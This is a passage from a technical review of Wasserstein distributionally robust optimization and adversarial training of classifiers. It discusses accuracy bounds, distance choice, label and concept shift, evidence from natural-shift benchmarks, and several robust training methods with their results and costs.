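The bound assumes that each unit of accuracy lost raises the mean loss by L_wrong − L_right, where L_right is the mean loss on correctly classified points. The adversary can raise the loss by at most V(ε) − V(0), so it can reduce accuracy by at most (V(ε) − V(0)) / (L_wrong − L_right). The fast version replaces V(ε) with either the linear forecast V(0) + εG or the loss after one gradient step, whichever makes the bound lower. The accuracy after that step serves as an upper bound.

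For a batch of 100 images and pixel changes of up to 8/255, computing both bounds took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds in total, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds.

The theorem holds only in the limit of small budgets, and the running example shows how quickly it can break down under W_2:

| Budget | Lower bound on the share kept | True share kept |
|---|---|---|
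| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 33% |

The bound fails above a budget of about 0.16 because it assumes that a new error adds 1.03 to a point's loss, the difference between the mean losses of wrong and right points. New errors add much less than this, since a point that has only just reached the boundary has a loss of 0.693. Moving the point at 0.6 to the boundary, for example, adds just 0.26.

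Bai and colleagues assume that no shift within the budget makes the classifier always right or always wrong. They also assume that the correctly classified points, as a group, shift by much less than the budget, and that the misclassified points do too. They explain the second assumption as requiring classes to be separated well enough that small attacks rarely succeed. As written, it is stricter and rules out ordinary attacks. An adversary that moves every image by ε in the same direction, without changing any prediction, already shifts both groups by the full budget. The result is therefore safer to use as a quick estimate than as a certificate.

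Some networks fell below the bound at 8/255, the budget used for the timings. A better estimate of V(ε) makes the bound more accurate, but takes longer to compute. Estimating it from the loss after a five-step attack takes five times as long as using a one-step attack, and a fifty-step attack takes ten times as long as a five-step one.

The bound also extends to unseen data from the same source, using a limit on how far a sample is likely to be from its population. That limit is proportional to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so going from one training image to 50,000 reduces the limit by only about 0.35%.

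### When the moved point changes class

If labels stay fixed, an adversary can move an input into another class and still count the model's new answer as an error. Sinha and colleagues took a test image of an 8 and lowered the penalty for moving it until each of their five networks misclassified it. The network trained with their method classified the result as a 3, and they observe that its mistakes look reasonable to the human eye. They count this in its favour, since its gradients point towards real examples of other digits. But if a person would also call the image a 3, the network's answer is correct. Fixed-label curves can therefore overstate the weakness of models whose gradients point towards real examples of other classes.

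Analysts usually try to keep moved images from changing class by making the budget small compared with the distance between classes. This works for pointwise attacks, but under W_2, one image in a test set of 10,000 can move 100 times the budget if the others stay put. An analyst can also cap each point's movement, or ask people to label a sample of the moved images and discard those that have changed class.

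Redrawing the labels avoids the problem and can change the diagnosis considerably. If the running classifier's probabilities are correct, one gradient step at a W_2 budget of 0.5 raises the expected loss by 0.064 with redrawn labels and by 0.241 with fixed labels. In this case, most of the apparent weakness under fixed labels comes from the labelling rule.

### When the distance doesn't match the data

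Every result so far depends on how the distance between data points is measured. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) explains that the geometry of the Wasserstein distance determines which shifts are plausible, and the radius determines how large they may be. If the distance is poorly chosen, the analyst will therefore study the wrong shifts at any radius.

An everyday change to an image can be large in pixel distance. If a small colour image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, moving the camera by one pixel changes almost every pixel from one extreme to the other. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, the straight-line distance between the two versions is about 55, over 100 times the limit of 0.5 commonly used in tests. An adversary held to that limit cannot make this change, but it can add carefully arranged noise that no camera would produce.

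In tabular data, the worst-case distribution depends on the units chosen for each feature. Suppose the running classifier has weights 0.8 and 0.6, and someone records the first feature in units half as large. Its values double and its weight falls to 0.4. All predictions stay the same, but every distance to the boundary grows by 39%. Converted back to the original units, the direction of steepest ascent changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.6), so the second feature now moves three times as far as the first. Changing the units would therefore reverse an analyst's ranking of the features by movement.

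The analyst can build existing knowledge into the distance. Sinha and colleagues assign some changes an infinite distance, which restricts an attack to a small region of an image or to selected features. Weights can reduce the distance assigned to changes in features that vary a lot in practice. Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the whole family of shifts to suit the vulnerabilities that need controlling. These choices let the analyst test a specific concern, but they reduce the chance of finding a weakness that nobody had thought of.

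An analyst can help set the budget by measuring the distance between real data sets from before and after a past shift. But in many dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution are far apart, so the raw distance greatly overstates the shift. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half. They average the squared distances between old and new halves, subtract the average squared distance between halves of the same sample, and take the square root of the absolute value of the result. In a test with 70 features and a known shift, the corrected estimate was accurate across a range of shift sizes.

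### When the worst case is implausible

Real shifts often don't follow the worst-case direction. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* measures how this affects robust methods by the gap between the worst-case loss within the budget and the loss under the shift that occurs. The gap is zero if the real shift is a worst case. Otherwise, a method that prepares for the worst case gives up some performance to protect against distributions that don't occur.

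The gap between random and worst-case shifts can be large even for a simple model. Suppose the classifier in the running example has 100 features and all four points have positive labels. If every point moves 0.5 in the same randomly chosen direction, the margins typically change by about 0.05 and the mean loss by about 0.02, up or down. If every point moves the same distance in the worst direction, the mean loss rises by 0.20, about ten times as much.

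A penalty on movement doesn't guarantee plausible samples, although defenders of the method reply that it keeps the adversary realistic. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* requires a worst-case distribution to raise the loss only through a "geometrically plausible shift" from the original, but even a small shift can produce an implausible sample. For example, changing a patient's recorded sex from male to female while leaving a diagnosis of prostate cancer in place is a short move between records, but such a patient is very unlikely to exist.

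A stress test can be useful without predicting what will happen. Cheng and colleagues argue that rare situations at the edge of the data often matter most in systems such as power grids and autonomous vehicles, and that ordinary data contain too few of them. For this purpose, it is enough that experts can judge whether the moved points could occur. Worst-case loss alone is not enough for choosing between two models for a new hospital, because the model with the lower worst-case loss may do worse on the patients who come.

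### When the meaning of the inputs changes

A model can also fail under concept shift, such as when a vaccine halves the risk of a disease at every age. A fixed-label adversary cannot produce this shift at any finite budget because it never changes the share of positive labels, nor can a redrawn-label adversary, because it keeps the risk at each age fixed.

Chen and Xia's error bound separates the two sources of damage:

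error on new data ≤ error on old data + (sensitivity of the model and loss) × (shift in inputs) + (sensitivity of the loss to the label) × (shift in labels)

The label shift is the average difference in labels between nearby old and new inputs. The model's sensitivity to its inputs is the maximum rate at which its output changes, a stricter measure than the average gradient G. This sensitivity multiplies only the input shift, so a model with a perfectly flat loss surface can still fail when the labels change.

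This limitation is more serious for some kinds of data than for others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that input shifts dominate in computer vision, because people label the same picture consistently. In tables, missing variables and hidden causes often change the relation between inputs and labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in this relation were the most common kind. An adversary that moves inputs is therefore better suited to images than to tables of people's incomes or health records.

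### Do natural shifts hit the same weak points?

If a model's vulnerability to adversarially moved points predicted its loss under natural shifts, developers could compare models before they had any data from the new setting. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this idea on 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions altered existing images, for example with blur, simulated fog or gradient-based attacks, while others used unmodified photographs from new sources.

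A model that is more accurate on the standard test set is usually more accurate on a new one. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted this relation on 78 standard models and used it to predict each model's accuracy under a shift. They define effective robustness as actual accuracy minus predicted accuracy. A model that reaches 70% where the fit predicts 67% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

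On ImageNetV2, a new test set built to reproduce the original one, models' effective robustness (how much better they did than expected) had a correlation of −0.05 with their robustness to projected gradient descent. Its correlation with robustness to blur, fog and similar corruptions was 0.24. A model's robustness to the attack was therefore practically no help in predicting its effective robustness on the new photographs.

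Among the standard models, by contrast, ordinary accuracy explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding, and between 83% and 95% on three other new data sets. A worst-case measure could therefore explain little more. The correlations with attacks cover only the remaining models, such as those trained for robustness or on extra data.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to attacks correlated more strongly with robustness to video shifts than with robustness to the other natural shifts. They tested each model on one video frame and then on whichever similar frame nearby gave the worst result. This resembles a pointwise attack, since the picture changes slightly, its label stays the same and the test keeps the worst result. Models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos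 and 4.9 on another.

But these models also had lower ordinary accuracy, which cancelled the benefit. On the worst frames, ResNet-50 models with robust training were on average 8.5 points less accurate than those without it on the first set, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. Attack results can therefore help explain losses under small natural variations, but they don't identify the model that will make the fewest errors.

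The study tests the worst-case distribution only indirectly. Its attacks applied the same limit to every image instead of sharing one budget across all of them, and it measured accuracy instead of loss. No model trained by distributionally robust optimization was available for ImageNet at the time. The study covers models from 2020 or earlier, so its numbers may not carry over to current ones.

Blanchet and colleagues' measure is closer to the method because it moves and reweights points under a shared budget. They found that networks trained on moved points were more stable when the measure emphasised movement, while networks trained to focus on high-loss records were more stable when it emphasised reweighting. This shows the measure responds as intended, but the test perturbations resemble those used in training. In the income and insurance experiments, all the training and evaluation records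 came from California, so the results can reveal weak subgroups in that state but can't show whether the measure predicts losses in another state or a later year.

Chen and Xia (2026) do use new domains: they trained a network on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, then tested it on 120 others. Their bound followed the test error closely across families, and the label shift accounted for most of the failures. On two image tasks the bound also rose and fell with the test error, although it was much too high on the harder one. However, computing the bound requires labels from the new domain, so it explains a loss that has already happened, whereas an adversary needs only the old data. The enzyme result suggests that an adversary limited to moving inputs would have missed the main cause of failure.

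A direct test would compute the loss-budget curves of many models on data from one place or period, then check whether the curves predict the models' losses in another place or period better than ordinary accuracy does. No such test of the W_2 worst case seems to exist. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* assembles suitable data, with 7,650 natural shifts between places from three tabular data sets. Since changes in the relation between inputs and labels are common in tabular data, the test should measure them separately. Otherwise, a poor prediction could mean either that the ascent had found the wrong weak points or that the inputs had hardly moved.

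## Does training on the moved points protect a model against shift?

Training on moved points makes classifiers harder to attack, but it usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered data. The evidence that it also helps under natural shifts is much weaker.

### The training loop

The version that Sinha and colleagues proposed in 2017 repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of data points.
2. Keep the weights fixed and move each point by gradient ascent on the loss minus the price of movement.
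3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the moved points, treating the new positions as constants.
4. Take one step against that gradient.
5. Discard the moved points and draw the next batch from the original data.

Step 3 looks like a mistake at first. The moved positions depend on the weights, so a small change in the weights also changes where the adversary goes, and the gradient ignores this. To see why it is still correct, write x* for the adversary's best position and V for the loss there minus the price. By the chain rule,

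gradient of V = (weight gradient of the loss at x*) + (change in x* as the weights change) × (slope of the penalised loss at x*)

The last factor is zero because x* is a peak. Economists call this result the envelope theorem. Sinha and colleagues prove it for a penalty weight γ greater than L, the maximum curvature of the loss in the inputs. This condition guarantees that each point has a single peak.

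In the running example, suppose training can change only the length of the weight vector, which starts at 1, and the penalty on moving points is 1.053. Lengthening the vector raises the mean loss at a rate of 0.03 on the four original points and 0.29 on the moved ones. Both kinds of training therefore shorten the vector, but training on the moved points shortens it much more.

| Training | Length of θ | Loss on original data | Worst-case loss, W_2 budget 0.5 | Worst-case error rate |
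|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.543 | 0.784 | 75% |
| On original points | 0.86 | 0.540 | 0.746 | 75% |
| On moved points | 0.54 | 0.556 | 0.682 | 75% |

The worst-case loss falls only because the classifier becomes less confident. Its decision boundary stays where it was, so an adversary that tries to maximize the number of errors does as much damage as before. Training a model with more weights can also move the boundary, but a lower worst-case loss isn't enough to show that it has moved.

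With a fixed penalty on moving points, the budget also shrinks during training. A penalty of 1.053 corresponds to a budget of 0.5 at the start but only 0.24 by the end, because the loss is flatter and the points move less. A developer who wants protection at 0.5 has to lower the penalty during training.

### What an inexact adversary costs

In practice the ascent stops a little short of the peak. If the penalised loss where it stops is at most δ below its maximum, the point is within √(2δ/(γ − L)) of the peak, because the penalised loss has downward curvature of at least γ − L. If the gradient with respect to the weights also changes by at most M per unit the point moves, the squared error in that gradient is at most 2M²δ/(γ − L).

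The same term appears in Sinha and colleagues' convergence guarantee. After T updates with a suitable step size,

average squared gradient of the robust loss ≤ 2M²δ/(γ − L) + C/√T

where C depends on the starting loss, the noise from sampling the data and the curvature of the robust loss. The second term shrinks with more training, at the same rate as in ordinary training of networks. The first does not, so sloppy ascent leaves a permanent error. Both grow as the price falls towards L. The theorem promises only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen at a poor set of weights. If the loss is convex in the weights, as for a linear classifier, the method approaches the best weights.

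When the penalty for moving a point is below that level, the ascent can reach the wrong peak of the loss, which harms training in a different way. In the three-unit network from the section on neural networks, the ascent moves right, to 0.5, while the worst loss is at −0.5. The unit responsible for the weakness is inactive at 0.5, so training on that point gives its weights a gradient of zero and never repairs the weakness.

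Sinha and colleagues tested training on moved points with small networks. In their two-dimensional data, a ring-shaped gap separated the classes, and about 70% of the points lay inside it. The training pushed the boundary outwards, away from this larger class. The boundary was nearly symmetric with smooth activations but lopsided with ReLUs, for which the guarantee fails. On MNIST, their network made fewer errors under projected gradient descent attacks than an ordinary network and three networks trained with other attacks, including projected gradient descent itself. This held whether the size of the attack was measured by straight-line distance, as in training, or by the largest change to any pixel. Against large perturbations, their network did worse than the alternatives.

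### Training as a game

In the loop above, the adversary starts afresh for every batch. García Trillos and García Trillos (2024), in *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics*, let both sides keep moving. Each data point has several movable copies, and the learner has several networks whose outputs it averages. All of these are particles with weights. In each round:

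- the copies move up the gradient of the loss minus the price of movement;
- the networks' parameters move down the gradient of the loss at the copies;
- each side shifts weight towards its more successful particles.

The weights of a data point's copies always add up to the same total, so the adversary can split a point's weight among its copies but cannot make one data point count for more than another.

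When both players follow gradients, they may never settle. Suppose the adversary picks a number a, the learner picks b, and the adversary wins a × b. The pair then circles the point (0, 0) forever, although its average over time approaches that point. The theorems therefore concern time averages, and show that these eventually form an approximate Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, the two players' possible gains from changing strategy add up to no more than a chosen tolerance, so the learner's worst-case penalised loss is within that tolerance of the lowest possible.

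The assumptions are restrictive. García Trillos and García Trillos require smooth, bounded losses on bounded domains, which sigmoid activations satisfy but plain ReLUs do not. The payoff must also be convex in the learner's distribution, which averaging the networks' outputs ensures for common losses, and concave in the adversary's. The result describes infinitely many particles, and the main theorem requires both sides to start with particles spread over the whole space of possible positions, an assumption the paper calls strong.

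The condition on step sizes also limits each particle's total travel to a distance proportional to the tolerance. With a small tolerance the particles barely move, so convergence comes mostly from reweighting particles that already cover the space. In a second theorem, which is closer to the subject here, the adversary's particles can start anywhere and move freely, provided the penalty for moving samples is high enough and the particles move much faster than the learner's. This supports the common practice of taking several ascent steps per weight update, although the networks must still start by covering the parameter space.

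The experiment on MNIST used two networks and four copies of each image. Accuracy was 94.49% on clean images and 55.32% under a 20-step projected gradient attack. An ordinary network trained for as long reached 98.41% on clean images and 0.68% under attack. Updating either side alone for five more epochs (passes through the data) changed the loss by less than 0.3%, which suggests that the pair was close to an equilibrium, at least within reach of gradient steps. The experiment didn't include a comparison with standard adversarial training, so it can't show whether the extra particles help.

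### A softer adversary

The inner maximisation is the hard part of all these methods. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with sampling. The adversary draws a random perturbation within the pointwise limit, with probability density proportional to exp(β × loss). At β = 0 this is uniform noise, and as β grows the samples concentrate where the loss is highest. The learner minimises the average loss over the samples.

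This changes the weight gradient. The adversary no longer maximises the quantity that the learner minimises, so the envelope argument fails and the effect of the weights on the adversary doesn't cancel:

gradient = average weight gradient + β × covariance of the loss and the weight gradient

The covariance term gives extra weight to samples with above-average loss. The training method, Abram, estimates both terms from a set of particles that are moved by noisy gradient ascent on the loss while the network trains.

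Ding and colleagues prove that Abram finds the best weights in the limit of many particles, assuming the problem is strongly convex in the weights. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for deep learning. Their bound on the squared error from using N particles shrinks like N^(−2/d) for inputs with d > 4 features. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, doubling the number of particles lowers this bound by less than 0.2%.

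The preprint, *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024), compares the batch version of Abram with training on fast gradient sign perturbations:

| Data and attack | Abram | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 99.28% | 99.44% |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent, 0.1 | 95.86% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 65.35% | 55.61% |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent, 8/255 | 11.22% | 43.65% |

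On CIFAR-10, Abram keeps more ordinary accuracy but gives little protection against a thorough search for harmful changes. This is probably because training used β = 1, which makes a position only 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as one whose loss is lower by 1. Harmful combinations of changes across thousands of pixels are rare, so most samples probably resemble random noise. Ding and colleagues conclude that the method works against some attacks but is weaker overall than standard optimisation.

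### Training deep networks against a shared budget

A shared budget creates a practical problem for training, because the right move for one image depends on the gradients of all the others, and these change after every update. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, the group behind the rectified DLR attack, approximate the solution batch by batch. Under W_2 and a small budget, images should move in proportion to their gradients, so a batch with steep gradients gets a larger share:

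batch budget = total budget × (G in the batch / G in the whole training set)

where G is the root-mean-square gradient. They estimate the denominator from a random tenth of the training images before each update.

The training loss extends TRADES, a method that adds the cross-entropy on the original images to a penalty for predictions that change when an image is moved. The adversary uses gradient ascent on the rectified DLR loss, so it doesn't use its budget on misclassified images. The learner uses cross-entropy instead, because the rectified DLR loss has zero gradient on misclassified images and so is useless for updating the weights. The envelope argument therefore no longer applies exactly, because the adversary and the learner optimise different functions.

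Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five RobustBench networks, all already trained against pointwise attacks, for up to 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255 in largest pixel change. Each cell gives accuracy before and after:

| Data used to train the original network | No attack | Pointwise attack | W_2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
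| CIFAR-10 only (with data filtering) | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, network 1 | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, network 2 | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

For all five networks, accuracy under the distributional attack rose, by an average of 5.4 points, and ordinary accuracy fell, by an average of 2.0 points. Pointwise robustness improved only for the two networks trained without extra data. Bai and colleagues suggest that the other three lost some of what they had learned from the larger data sets. Of these three, Network 2 seems to have the best trade-off, since it gained 3.8 points under the distributional attack and lost 1.0 point of ordinary accuracy.

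These results are the best of eight settings for each network, and the results varied widely between settings. Retraining only the last layer of the TRADES network left its accuracy under the W_2 attack lower than before retraining in all four versions. Retraining every layer of network 1 with a high learning rate cut its accuracy under the same attack from 53.16% to 18.69%.

The final test also used the same kind of attack as training. Le and colleagues' two-stage attack is considerably stronger, so some of the gain from fine-tuning might disappear under it.

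### The price in accuracy, computing time and data

A drop in ordinary accuracy could be a flaw of the training method or a limit that no method can overcome. Mehrabi and colleagues examine the second possibility by assuming unlimited data and computing power. Standard risk is the expected loss on unshifted data, and adversarial risk is the worst-case loss under a W_2 budget. For each class of models, they look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither risk can be lowered without raising the other.

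In linear regression with squared loss, the adversarial risk is (√(standard risk) + ε|θ|)², so a shorter weight vector has a lower adversarial risk at the same standard risk. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and the budget ε is 0.5. The true weights then have a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.25. The most robust model shrinks them to 42% of their length, which lowers the adversarial risk to 1.87 but raises the standard risk to 1.33. More data wouldn't remove this tradeoff, because it exists even when the true weights are known exactly.

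For linear classifiers judged by their error rate, the trade-off can disappear. Mehrabi and colleagues draw each class from a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the two clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. If the clouds are round and the adversary's moves are measured in straight-line distance, the error rates with and without the adversary depend only on the direction of the classifier's weights, and both are lowest when the weights point from one centre to the other.

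The trade-off returns when distance is measured as the largest change in any feature. The adversary can then exploit every feature with a non-zero weight, so dropping a weakly informative feature may improve robustness even though it helps on ordinary data. The exact frontier is less certain here because the derivation wrongly treats the error count as a convex function of the weights.

Mehrabi and colleagues also study two-layer networks with random first-layer weights, using the small-budget approximation. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both risks but didn't remove the trade-off.

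Training on the moved points also takes longer than ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues' loop took 5 to 10 times as long. In Bai and colleagues' method, one update on 512 images requires 20 ascent steps, plus gradients for about 4,000 further images to estimate G. That is roughly 30 times the gradient computations of an ordinary update, which is one reason to fine-tune existing networks instead of starting from scratch.

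Robust training also overfits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that robustness on test data starts to fall partway through training, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Standard adversarial training has the same problem, and stopping early is a common remedy. They attribute the overfitting to sampling error, because the adversary moves only the training points and the network can learn to resist those particular moves. Their adversary therefore moves the points within a Wasserstein limit and then reweights them within a Kullback-Leibler limit. They report that this reduces the overfitting with almost no extra computation.

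Their accompanying guarantee says that, with high probability, the robust training loss is an upper limit on the loss under pointwise attack for new data. It needs a reweighting limit larger than

(number of small balls needed to cover the data space) × log(4/radius of the balls) / n

Liu and colleagues argue that this is practical because images vary in few independent ways, about 13 for MNIST. But covering even a 13-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes 5^13, or about 1.2 billion, balls of radius 0.1 if distance is the largest change in any coordinate. With 60,000 images, the divergence limit would have to exceed 75,000, whereas doubling the weight of one point in the running example gave a divergence of 0.144. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

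### Does the protection carry over to natural shifts?

In their 2025 experiments, Bai and colleagues and Ding and colleagues tested only attacks on the original test sets, and Liu and colleagues say their work mainly concerns shifts caused by attacks. The evidence on natural shifts is older and mixed. Bai and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Volpi and colleagues that used Wasserstein training to improve performance on unseen data distributions. In Taori and colleagues' video tests, ResNet-50 models with robust training made more errors than those without it.

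In the running example, whether training on moved points helps depends on the direction of the shift. If every point moves 0.5 towards the wrong side, the classifier trained on moved points has a mean loss of 0.673, compared with 0.717 for the one trained on the original points. If every point moves 0.5 the other way, its loss is 0.455, compared with 0.398. Each classifier misclassifies one point in four in both cases. There is no general reason to expect a natural shift to go in the harmful direction, so a model trained to protect against that direction by being less confident everywhere may do worse on average.

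The choice of distance limits the protection further, because training against small pixel changes does not expose a network to the larger changes that even a slight camera movement can cause. Under concept shift, where the correct label for the same input changes, training with fixed labels teaches the model to keep making predictions that are now wrong.
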